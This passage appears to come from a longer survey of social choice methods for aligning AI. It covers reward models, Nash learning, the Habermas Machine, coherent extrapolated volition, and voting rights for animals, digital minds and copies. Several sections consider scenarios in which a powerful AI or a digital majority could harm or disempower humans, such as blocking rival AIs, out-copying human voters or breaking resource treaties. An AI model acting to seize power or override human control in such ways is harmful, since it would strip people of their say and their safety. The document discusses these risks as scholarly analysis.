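| Any method with one comparison per annotator | At least about η/2 |
| Nash learning, described below | About η/2 |
| A standard reward model | At least about η, and at most a multiple of η² |

More reliable annotators make the worst case worse because occasional mistakes help show how strongly an annotator prefers one option. An annotator who nearly always picks option a over option b might care a little or a lot, but one who picks option a only 60% of the time can't care very much.

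Developers normally limit how far tuning can move a model from its original behaviour. Under this limit, a standard reward model can do far worse, while Nash learning keeps its guarantee. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) explain in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the reward model's distortion can grow exponentially with η, or even be unbounded, depending on which pairs the annotators compare.

These are worst cases. In the 100-agent example, the Borda count loses no utility, because y has both the highest Borda score and the highest total utility.

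### Maximising the reward of the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues propose replacing the single reward with several. Their method sorts annotators into groups with similar preferences, fits a reward model for each group, and tunes the language model to maximize the lowest group reward. They report that this method did better than existing ones on two fairly small language models.

This protects small groups but can leave everybody else worse off. In the 100-agent example, the best result for the worst-off group comes from a model that gives y five times out of seven and s the other two. Groups A and C then get 5.7 units per agent on average, and B gets 8.6. Compared with always giving y, the 15 agents in C gain 1.7 units each, while the 85 others lose between 1.4 and 2.3 each. The total falls from 800 to 657 units.

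The method also depends on how it divides people into groups. A minority loses its protection if the method merges it with a larger group, and a handful of annotators treated as their own group can influence the model as much as everyone else combined. The method must also compare rewards between groups, which raises the old question of whether one person's utility can be compared with another's.

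### Nash learning from pairwise preferences

Nash learning from human feedback treats training as a game between two models, without using scores. Each model writes an answer, and the one whose answer more people prefer does better. The aim is a model that no rival can beat more than half the time. Developers try to reach this by repeatedly training the model against versions of itself.

If one answer beats every other in a majority vote, the ideal model under Nash learning always gives that answer. In a Condorcet cycle with three equally matched answers, where x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, it gives each a third of the time. If it gave x more often, a rival model could exploit this by giving z. Nash learning can therefore handle cycles without ranking the answers, whereas a reward model has to impose an order that the majority preferences don't have.

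This method has the best worst-case guarantee, but unlike the Borda count, it does not favor compromise. In the 100-agent example, it always chooses x, as simple majority rule does, and leaves 45 agents with nothing. It therefore does worse in this example than an ordinary reward model.

In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) reduce this problem by giving different users different answers. Suppose half the users get one unit of benefit from the first of two answers and nothing from the second, and the other half have the opposite tastes. Any single policy gives users an average of half a unit, but a model given each user's group can give everyone a full unit.

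Their method extends the Nash guarantee to every group on a list, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. Under ordinary Nash learning, the worst-served group could have had 28% more utility from the single policy best for it, compared with 8% more under their method.

Tailoring a model to each user works well for questions about coffee, and probably for most questions that people ask a chatbot, because one user's answer doesn't have to bind anyone else. It can't help when an AI system makes one decision for everybody, such as which patient gets a kidney. Halpern and colleagues also mention the worry that a tailored model will only reinforce what its user already believes.

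### Choosing the objective openly

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) notes that developers can end up with a Borda count even when they mean to stay neutral about how to combine preferences. One response is to make the choice explicit. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) presents training objectives that correspond to different voting rules, so a developer can pick a rule and know which properties it has.

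Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from the effects on people instead. They assume that an answer has measurable features and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of them. A model's impact is a list of numbers, one for each feature, showing how much more or less of it the model's choices deliver on average than a coin toss would. Multiplying each number by a person's weight for that feature and adding the results shows how well the model serves that person.

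The advantage is that any demand about people's welfare becomes a simple constraint on this list. A developer can ask for the highest total welfare, or for the highest total that leaves nobody below some minimum. Setting that minimum as high as possible gives the worst-off person the most protection. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that imposing a minimum has the same effect as giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it.

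The 100-agent example shows the trade-off, using a model that can mix its answers:

| Minimum for every agent | How often it gives y | How often it gives s | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 800 |
| 5 | 83% | 17% | 717 |
| 5.7 (the highest possible) | 71% | 29% | 657 |

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the approach on the preferences of 2,387 annotators who had compared chatbot answers. Some annotators did worse than under a coin toss, both when the model maximised total welfare and when it learned from pooled feedback in the usual way. Setting a minimum prevented this but lowered average welfare, and stricter minimums lowered it further. Most of the drop came from protecting a few people whose preferences were very different from everyone else's.

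They also found a link with lottery voting, in which a randomly picked annotator decides each question. A model trained on pooled feedback has the same average effect on each person as this lottery if it chooses between answers with the probabilities that its rewards imply. Pooled feedback therefore gives minorities some influence until tuning concentrates the model's choices on the highest-reward answers.

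If the chosen features leave out something a minority cares about, the guarantee doesn't cover it. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that whoever sets the minimum also has a great deal of power, but they reply, fairly, that developers already exercise this power when they decide whom to hire as annotators.

### The Habermas Machine

Developers can also use AI to help a group reach a decision of its own. In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind described an experiment with the Habermas Machine, a system they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. The system drafted statements on divisive political questions that small groups of people in Britain could endorse.

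Each participant wrote down an opinion. A language model drafted several possible group statements, and a second model predicted how each participant would rank them. The system then used a voting rule to combine the predicted rankings, one that picks the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. Participants criticised the leading statement, and the system used their criticisms to write and select a revised version.

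More than 5,700 people took part in the research. They preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Members of a group tended to agree with one another more after the process. A virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the British public produced similar results.

An analysis of the texts found that successful statements respected the majority's position while including points from people who disagreed with it. The voting rule can't explain this, since it would have chosen x in the 100-agent example. The drafting protected dissenters, because the system could write new compromises and dissenters could criticise them. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, some members' opinions were secretly left out when the system wrote a statement, and those members were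 more likely to reject the result.

Dissenters could influence the statement but not block it, so they had less power than a Quaker who cannot unite with a proposal. They also had little to lose, because no policy depended on the outcome. The researchers noted that the system did not check facts or keep discussions on topic.

Later researchers have looked for methods with firmer guarantees. In generative social choice, a language model writes a set of statements intended to include one that represents each sufficiently large group. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues choose a single statement using the veto core, which gives dissenters the right to block some statements, whereas the Habermas Machine only let them voice their objections.

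### Coherent extrapolated volition

All these methods start from what people say they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI safety, argued that an extremely powerful AI should instead act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be. The AI would predict these wishes for all of humanity and act where they agree.

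Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and hands Fred box A has done what he asked but hasn't helped him. Fred's volition, in Yudkowsky's sense, is for box B.

Yudkowsky distinguishes three ways a prediction of someone's wishes can be weak. The prediction may be uncertain (spread), the wishes may contradict each other (muddle), or they may be so far from what the person now thinks that the person could not understand them (distance).

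Agreement between people's wishes depends on how strong and clear the wishes are as well as how many people share them, so it "is not a simple question of a majority vote". A weak, muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%. If the AI added up strengths, each person in the smaller group would have to care more than six times as much as each person in the larger one. Yudkowsky gives no formula and doesn't say how to measure strength.

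It is also meant to let disagreement cancel agreement more easily than agreement builds up. The AI needs broad consent to steer humanity towards a specific future, but much less to prevent a specific disaster. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks that would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

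These rules weigh how strongly people care and make change harder than inaction, two ideas from earlier debates. Before publishing the essay, Yudkowsky came to doubt the second idea. He added that the rules might make it too hard to correct the programmers' first design, since a group that has to compromise on everything can hardly agree to stop compromising. McGann makes the same objection to high thresholds. Yudkowsky therefore moved the rules from the AI's starting design to a set of options that humanity might later choose.

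### When the AI does nothing

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, says the AI should leave alone any matter on which people's idealised wishes disagree. If everyone wants to stay alive but people want different pizza toppings, the AI should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings.

If an AI leaves people alone when they disagree about pizza, no one is harmed. Critics ask what happens if people disagree about whether to protect an unpopular minority. Suppose 80% of people want to kill the other 20% and take their resources. Humanity doesn't agree on whether the AI should help with the killing or prevent it. If the AI therefore did nothing, the majority could go ahead. The unanimity rule has the same weakness, which is why the factory owner could keep polluting under it.

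Defenders of the proposal reply that the majority's idealised wishes would be kinder than its present ones. Much hatred rests on false beliefs, and people who knew more and had thought longer might give it up. This is plausible for many prejudices but not guaranteed. Some people may simply value a world without the minority, and facts and arguments might not change their minds.

Another reply is that the AI weighs how strong preferences are as well as how many people hold them. People who face death care far more about the outcome than people who would gain a little land. Arbital uses this argument to reassure vegans that even a small group that strongly objected to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because few people would gain much from it in a world with such a powerful AI. The reply works if the majority is greedy or indifferent. It is weaker when a large majority hates the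 minority intensely and the minority therefore most needs help.

The best answer for the proposal's defenders is that Yudkowsky requires less agreement to prevent something than to impose it. Stopping a massacre rules out one specific disaster, so it should need much less agreement than imposing a new way of life. But this depends on how the AI describes the choice. The majority could say that the AI was forcing an unwanted policy on 80% of humanity, much as opponents of the Civil Rights Act said that it took away business owners' freedom. The proposal would have to specify which description counts before we could tell what the AI would do.

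Some defenders also point out that people would still have police, courts and armies to prevent killing if the AI did not intervene. But these would do little to protect a minority whose government sides with the majority. Critics add that an AI with this much power might prevent anyone from building another AI that would protect the minority.

### Too much power for a majority or for a minority

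Yudkowsky anticipated a related complaint, that his plan risked "a tyranny of the extrapolated majority". An alternative is for the AI to give each person their own idealised wish. He answered that people under a collective system could later decide to give individuals this freedom, but people under an individual system could never vote to change it, so any mistake in its rules would be permanent. He also doubted that leaving everyone alone is always kind, since a six-month-old baby's own wishes might not include growing into an adult.

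Giving minorities more power to protect themselves could also let a cruel minority extort everyone else. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested a kind of parliament in which delegates for different views bargain, and a randomly chosen delegate decides everything if they fail to agree. Arbital reports an objection from Thomas Cederborg, who imagines that 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to suffer, and that the suffering they would cause is 100 times as bad as the best future is good. For everyone else, the random choice is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The other 99% would do better to hand over all their resources in return for being left in peace. In a 2023 note, Yudkowsky accepts that this rules out such a lottery as the fallback.

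Arbital also considers the possibility that 90% of people would, even on reflection, happily keep artificial beings as slaves. It suggests checking the result as a whole against the idealised wishes of the people who built the AI. If they would reject it, the AI would try again without the parts of people's wishes that, given unchecked power, would ignore others' welfare. If the builders would reject that result too, the AI would shut down.

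This would protect the artificial beings only if the builders' idealised wishes were better than the majority's. It would also give a small, unelected group a veto over what the rest of humanity wanted.

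## Who is counted when agents can be animals, digital minds or copies

If most people would happily keep artificial beings as slaves, one remedy is to give those beings a say. No voting rule can settle whether they should have a say, because every rule needs a list of agents and a weight for each before the first vote. Anonymity requires equal treatment only for agents already on the list.

Who is on the list can change the result. In the 100-agent example, x beats y by 55 votes to 45 under simple majority rule. If the group leaves 11 members of A off the list, y beats x by 45 votes to 44 and also beats z and s, although nobody's preferences have changed.

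In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) separates three questions that designers must answer if an AI system is to act on the values of a group. These are standing (who counts), measurement (how the designers find out what each of them wants) and aggregation (how the system combines the answers, including how much weight each one gets). The designers can't leave these questions to the group, because a vote on who may vote already needs a list of voters. In the United States, for example, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

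Baum argues that learning from society can only reduce how much designers impose their own ethics, not spare them from doing so, as some hope. That reduction still matters, since designers impose less by consulting eight billion people than by consulting only themselves.

### Who has standing

Suppose a self-driving car learns from its passengers whether to drive fast or save energy. Passengers gain from speed, while people outside the car bear much of the harm from pollution and have no say. Baum cites a study in which energy use per mile varied by 13% depending on the car's programming, a difference that would be large across all the world's cars.

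About a quarter of humanity is under 15, but excluding children from a vote may do little harm if their parents look after their interests. Future generations have less protection, because people tend to care less about the distant future. Animals have even less. Robots already manage livestock in some places, and a robot that learned its values from farm managers might treat animals worse than a farmhand with some sympathy for them. If it also learned values from the animals, it might find kinder ways to farm, or conclude that it should set the animals free.

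Researchers disagree about whether any current AI system is sentient, meaning able to have good or bad experiences. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) note that experts have not agreed on a test for consciousness, and that many popular theories are compatible with existing systems having some degree of consciousness.

Humans will probably decide whether future digital minds get a vote. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, the median forecast was that 60% of citizens would believe digital minds exist ten years after the first one. The median forecasts for public support were 50% for basic protection from harm and 30% for wider civil rights. If those forecasts are right, digital minds would lose a referendum on their right to vote, even if they had a good claim to it.

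### Learning what a cow wants

Cows and frogs can't answer questionnaires. Researchers can watch their behaviour or scan their brains, but must then guess what the results mean. They can't do either with future people. Baum concludes that beings like these may need proxies who express views on their behalf. Somebody has to choose the proxy, which raises the question of standing again, because a farmer and an animal-rights campaigner would cast a cow's vote very differently.

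Measuring preferences can go wrong even with people. An environmentalist may drive fast while believing that everyone should drive slowly. A self-driving car would speed if it were designed to copy her driving, but not if it were designed to follow her stated opinion. Designers might be able to work out an AI system's preferences from its software, though the code could be too complex to interpret without help.

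### How much each agent counts

Giving every individual one vote makes little sense if bacteria are included. Weighting votes by intelligence would solve that problem, but people who recommend it usually assume that humans will get the most weight. Baum points out that the same principle would give humans less weight than a more sophisticated AI.

Another possibility is to give each species the same fixed total weight and divide it among its members. Ants could then never outvote people by breeding. But the last few members of a dying species would together count as much as all of humanity.

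Digital minds may also think much faster than humans. Participants in *Ideas wanted*, an online discussion of democracy among copied human minds, asked whether a mind that runs at ten times human speed should get ten votes, since it would experience a four-year government as lasting 40 years. One participant objected that speed costs money, so the rich would get more votes.

### Moret's proposal to count all sentient beings

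Under coherent extrapolated volition, in which an AI acts on humanity's idealised wishes, animals count only as far as people would care about them after reflection. *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (Moret, 2023) proposes counting them directly. Under this proposal, a superintelligent AI would act on what all present and future sentient beings would agree they want if they could think for much longer in better circumstances.

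Moret compares leaving animals out with having an AI extrapolate only the wishes of men, or only those of the chief executive whose company built it. On reflection, men might want the AI to give women's interests equal weight, and the chief executive might turn out to care about everybody. But the people left out would be foolish to rely on this if the designers could count them directly. Moret thinks animals are in a worse position, because people care most about those who resemble them, and factory farming shows how much suffering humans will inflict for a small benefit.

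The possible harm is also much larger. A civilisation that spread through space could take wild animals to other planets or run simulations detailed enough to contain suffering minds. Digital minds would be easy to copy, and wild animals would keep breeding and suffering on their own. Moret argues that even a small chance of suffering on this scale is a strong reason to give the victims direct influence over the AI.

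To find out what a squirrel would want on reflection, the AI would model the squirrel's mind and work out how the model's wishes would change with more knowledge and better reasoning, without altering the squirrel itself. Moret admits that nobody knows what such a model would want. It is doubtful that a mind able to judge the future of the planet would still have a squirrel's point of view, though it would probably still want to avoid pain.

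Future beings raise a different problem. An AI that tried to satisfy whoever would exist after it acted could create a trillion minds whose only wish was for a certain light to stay on, leave the light on, and ignore everyone else. Moret avoids this by having the AI count, at each moment, only the beings that exist then. New beings count once they exist, and those already counted would foresee this and have a reason not to create a flood of such minds. The rule stops the AI from creating them on its own initiative, but it doesn't protect against somebody else doing so.

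Moret also considers the worry that predators' wishes would make the AI violent, and replies that their prey would count too and would care far more about not suffering. Moret answers the complaint that most people would vote against the proposal by arguing that such a vote would leave out most of those affected. This is a fair answer about justice, but a powerful group that objected could still fight the proposal and leave animals worse off than before.

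Moret accepts that risk and adds that an AI that valued digital minds might create enormous numbers of them and then fail to recognise their pain, whereas an AI that cared only about humans would have less reason to create them. Moret therefore concludes that there are strong reasons for the proposal, but leaves open whether they outweigh the reasons against it.

### Ants and aliens

Readers who discussed the paper online asked where sentience begins and whether an ant would count as much as a person. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, roughly 2.5 million for every human, so human wishes would hardly matter if each ant counted equally. Moret answered with a formula left out of the published paper. It multiplies the probability that a being is sentient by the strength its interests would have if it were.

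Even with such discounts, ants could outweigh people. Suppose an ant has a 10% chance of being sentient and its interests would be one ten-thousandth as strong as a person's. Each ant then counts for one hundred-thousandth of a person, and all ants together outweigh humanity by 25 to 1. One critic added that an ant needs only about one ten-millionth of the resources a person needs. Unless a person counted for about ten million times as much as an ant, an AI could satisfy more interests by replacing people with ants.

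Moret replied that ants' idealised wishes might be nothing like their present ones, and that the AI would let humanity die out only if no other outcome reconciled everyone's wishes better. He thought human extinction unlikely but not impossible under the proposal. He said the exchange had made him less confident that anyone should carry it out.

Another critic denied that morality requires anyone to count animals. On this view, the builders of an AI should count all humans because people they exclude might build a rival or refuse to cooperate. Excluding some humans would also make members of the coalition fear being excluded next. The critic added that animals can't bargain, and that if people care about animals, their own wishes already reflect it.

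Moret answered that young children can't bargain either, and that a company strong enough to succeed alone would have no reason to include anyone else. The critic reasonably replied that "all humans" is an easy line to agree on and that including children is a small burden. But that reply doesn't help people outside a company that needs no allies. If standing depends on power, the agents least able to defend themselves are also the easiest to leave out.

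The danger of admitting unknown minds is harder to dismiss. Suppose the members of an alien civilisation each mildly dislike the existence of humans, and there are so many of them that their total distaste outweighs humanity's wish to live. An AI that added up everyone's wishes would then kill us. This is a larger version of the earlier case of small gains for many and a grave loss for one. Counting only humans has the same fault, but including others makes it more dangerous when nobody knows what they will want. Mill's answer, to ignore preferences that express only distaste for others, would work here too.

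### A digital majority

Humans might create digital minds that form an electoral majority. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that software is quick to copy and that digital minds could earn the money for more hardware. If a single mind and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber eight billion humans after 33 days. With equal votes, they could then control taxes, welfare payments and property law.

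Humans could lose out if digital minds also receive welfare payments. Digital minds will probably need less to live on, so an equal basic income split with enough of them could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead paid whoever would benefit most, the money might go to digital minds, because the amount that keeps a human alive for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

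*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* replies that fair treatment does not require equal payments. Many countries pay disabled people benefits that others don't receive, so a government could pay humans more because they need more. This is a good reply about fairness, but a digital majority would still have to vote for the payments.

Humans would be in less danger if digital minds disagreed with one another, because humans could then find allies among them. Shulman and Bostrom expect some digital minds to differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat. The danger is greatest when most of the new voters are copies with the same interests, since humans would then be a persistent minority.

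Digital minds could dominate through their capacity for well-being as well as their numbers. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is far better than humans at turning resources into well-being. Under the utilitarian sum, a single super-beneficiary could outweigh everyone else. Equal voting protects humans against one such mind, because it gets only one vote, but not against a billion ordinary digital minds.

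### Copies in the 100-agent example

Suppose the 15 agents in group C can copy themselves, and each copy has the same preferences as the original. If C adds 11 copies, it has 26 members, and y beats x by 56 votes to 55. If it adds 71 instead, it has 86 of the 171 votes, and its favourite, s, beats every other option.

Copying also works when the group picks the option with the highest total, because each new member of C adds 10 units to the total for s but only 4 to the total for y. With n members in C, the totals are 150 + 10n for s and 740 + 4n for y. Option s has the highest total once n reaches 99.

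The number of copies C needs depends on the rule:

| Rule | Members C needs for s to win | Copies |
|---|---|---|
| Two thirds needed to replace s | 43 | 28 |
| Simple majority | 86 | 71 |
| Borda count | 86 | 71 |
| Highest total utility | 99 | 84 |
| Proportional veto core, with s the only option left | 256 | 241 |

The two-thirds rule is the easiest to exploit here because s is the status quo, so C only needs enough members to block a change. If C wanted to replace the status quo, it would need more copies under a higher threshold. C needs the most members to exploit the veto core, because group A can block s until C has 135 members, and z remains available until C has more than three quarters of the votes. If the group drew one ballot at random, s would never be certain to win, but its chance would rise from 15% to just over 50% once C had 86 members.

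Copies of an AI model tend to make the same mistakes, so a group has good reason to discount their votes on questions of fact. This is not a reason to discount their interests, since a hundred identical minds in pain may suffer a hundred times as much as one.

### Sharing a vote or limiting copies

The simplest remedy is to make copies share the original's vote. Group C would then have 15 votes however many members it had, and x would win again. Shulman and Bostrom think that human societies would probably adopt a rule like this if people could duplicate themselves before an election.

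This is unfair to the copies. If C has 86 members, each gets about a sixth of a vote, although it may have as much at stake as anyone in A or B. Shulman and Bostrom themselves propose a principle under which two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status however they came into existence. They later add in the 2023 paper that equal status does not always require equal treatment. Even so, human parents don't lose half a vote when their child turns 18, so anyone who defends giving copies less than a full vote must explain why copying should be different.

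The best explanation is that children grow up to disagree with their parents. One participant in *Ideas wanted* therefore suggested giving copies full votes after a waiting period in which their views could diverge. Another replied that people could design minds that don't diverge. Basing voting shares on ancestry also doesn't work when a company designs a million new minds from scratch, because those minds have no original whose vote they can share.

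Limiting reproduction would deal with both copies and new designs. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that humans could have a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. Governments would surely restrict this, perhaps by issuing permits or by requiring parents to set aside enough money for each child, so similar limits on digital minds would not single them out unfairly.

The main difficulty is enforcement. Anyone with enough hardware could make copies in secret, so Bostrom and Shulman accept that governments would need to inspect privately owned computers. The group must also decide whether illegal copies can vote. Letting them vote would reward whoever made them, but refusing would create an underclass that did nothing wrong. The 2023 paper favours limiting the copies' political power to remove the incentive to make them.

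One participant in *Ideas wanted* proposed that anyone who creates an illegal copy should have their rights transferred to it. This would deter most people from making one, but if someone made a hundred, each copy would inherit a hundredth of a vote and a hundredth of the creator's property.

Whoever controls the permits can also shape the electorate. Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* that people could try to change a society's combined values by changing who belongs to it, through fertility policy or even genocide. A government that let its supporters copy themselves, but not its opponents, could win every election without stopping anyone from voting.

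### Reserved rights for humans

A constitution could reserve some rights for humans, such as a guaranteed income or a share of property, instead of controlling who votes. States already favour their own citizens over poorer foreigners, and Shulman and Bostrom consider whether humans could favour their own species in the same way. They warn that people have used similar arguments to defend racial oppression. An appeal to community also would not exclude digital minds that work alongside humans as advisers or assistants.

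Baum compares denying AIs the vote, on the grounds that they would win elections, to apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to a Black majority. The comparison is fair if humans keep all the votes, but less fair if digital minds can vote on everything except the rights that keep humans alive, because protecting a minority's food and homes is different from letting that minority rule everyone else.

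In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) explain what a digital mind would lose without a vote. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain with roughly the mind of an ordinary adult. Emma must live under laws and economic arrangements that she can't influence, and her makers prevent her from developing political opinions because they fear annoying customers. Bradley and Saad argue that this wrongs her, because rational agents have a strong interest in having a say over such arrangements. Appointing an officer to defend her interests within the company would help, but the company controls only a small part of the society she lives in.

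Reserved rights also need someone to enforce them. If digital minds eventually make up most of the electorate, the police and the courts, humans will have to rely on their goodwill.

### Minds designed to respect human rights

Shulman and Bostrom therefore suggest creating a large majority of happy digital minds that want to protect humans and will design their successors to want the same. Humans could then give them equal votes without fearing the result.

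Many people would object to parents who engineered a child's genes to make it obedient. Shulman and Bostrom see two differences between this and choosing a digital mind's preferences. Parents can leave a child's natural starting point alone, whereas a programmer has to choose some set of preferences. An engineered child might also have other desires that conflict with the desire to obey, while a digital mind might have no such conflict.

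Bradley and Saad doubt that this would work for a mind like Emma. Her makers have to shape her values through long training because they can't write in the right ones at the start. She can't consent in advance to the training that produces her consent. She should also be free to reflect on her values, and if she came to reject them, her earlier agreement would no longer justify how people treated her. This objection has less force when the implanted value is modest. For example, wanting humans to survive demands much less of Emma than wanting to serve them.

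Designing friendly voters also undermines the reason for holding a vote, because if designers choose what most voters want, an election measures the designers' wishes. A company or government could use the same technique for any cause, so it is safe only if the group already controls who may design voters. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once voters can be designed this way, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the creation of minds.

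### Dividing resources in advance

Humans and digital minds might avoid much of this conflict by agreeing on their shares beforehand. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: give everything to humans, give everything to super-beneficiaries, or give super-beneficiaries 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01%. For someone who wants the greatest total well-being, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. It might also be more than 90% as good for humans as having everything, because digital minds could create so much wealth. If they made the economy a million times larger, 0.01% of it would be 100 times today's entire economy.

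If each side has an even chance of ending up with everything, the gamble is worth 50% of the best outcome to each, while the split is worth at least 90%. Humans should prefer the split unless they are more than 90% sure of winning, and digital minds unless they are more than 99.99% sure. The split also appeals to people who don't know which side has the better moral claim, because it avoids a disaster for either.

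*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that the estimate of 90% needs more support. The estimate is presumably based on the assumption that extra wealth hardly helps people who are already very rich. Suppose instead that each tenfold increase in wealth does humans the same amount of good. The split gives them four fewer such increases than having everything would, so they get 90% of the possible gain only if having everything would have brought 40. If having everything would have made them a million times richer, they would get two of six increases, or a third of the gain. They should still accept the split if they thought their chance of winning was below a third.

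The agreement is easiest to make while neither side knows who will win, just as Buchanan's card players can agree on rules before the cards are dealt. Later, a secure digital majority could take the humans' 0.01% and lose nothing. Humans will probably hold power first, and they could also refuse to hand over the 99.99%. Most of the digital minds would not yet exist when humans made the agreement, so someone would have to negotiate for them.

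It would also have to last a very long time. Digital minds may think thousands of times faster than humans. At a thousand times human speed, they would experience 80,000 years during one 80-year human life. Bostrom and Shulman observe that if wars and revolutions came as often in those years as they usually do in ours, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them.

They suggest that "treaty bots", AI systems built to enforce an agreement permanently, might solve this. The two sides could build one together, but this fails if humans can't detect a hidden flaw. Or the less capable side could design it and the more capable side inspect it, but this fails if humans can't design a good enough system.

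In their 2023 paper, Bostrom and Shulman keep the 99.99% compromise but tentatively add three possible minimums for humans, each of which they consider harder to defend than the one before. The first is that everyone should have at least a fantastically good life. The second is that everyone should have at least a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe, which for eight billion people comes to 0.0008% of the total. The third is that present-day humanity should control a significant fraction, such as 10%. A 10% share is a thousand times the remaining 0.01%, so humans would be much better off, but a digital majority would also have a thousand times more to gain by breaking the agreement.
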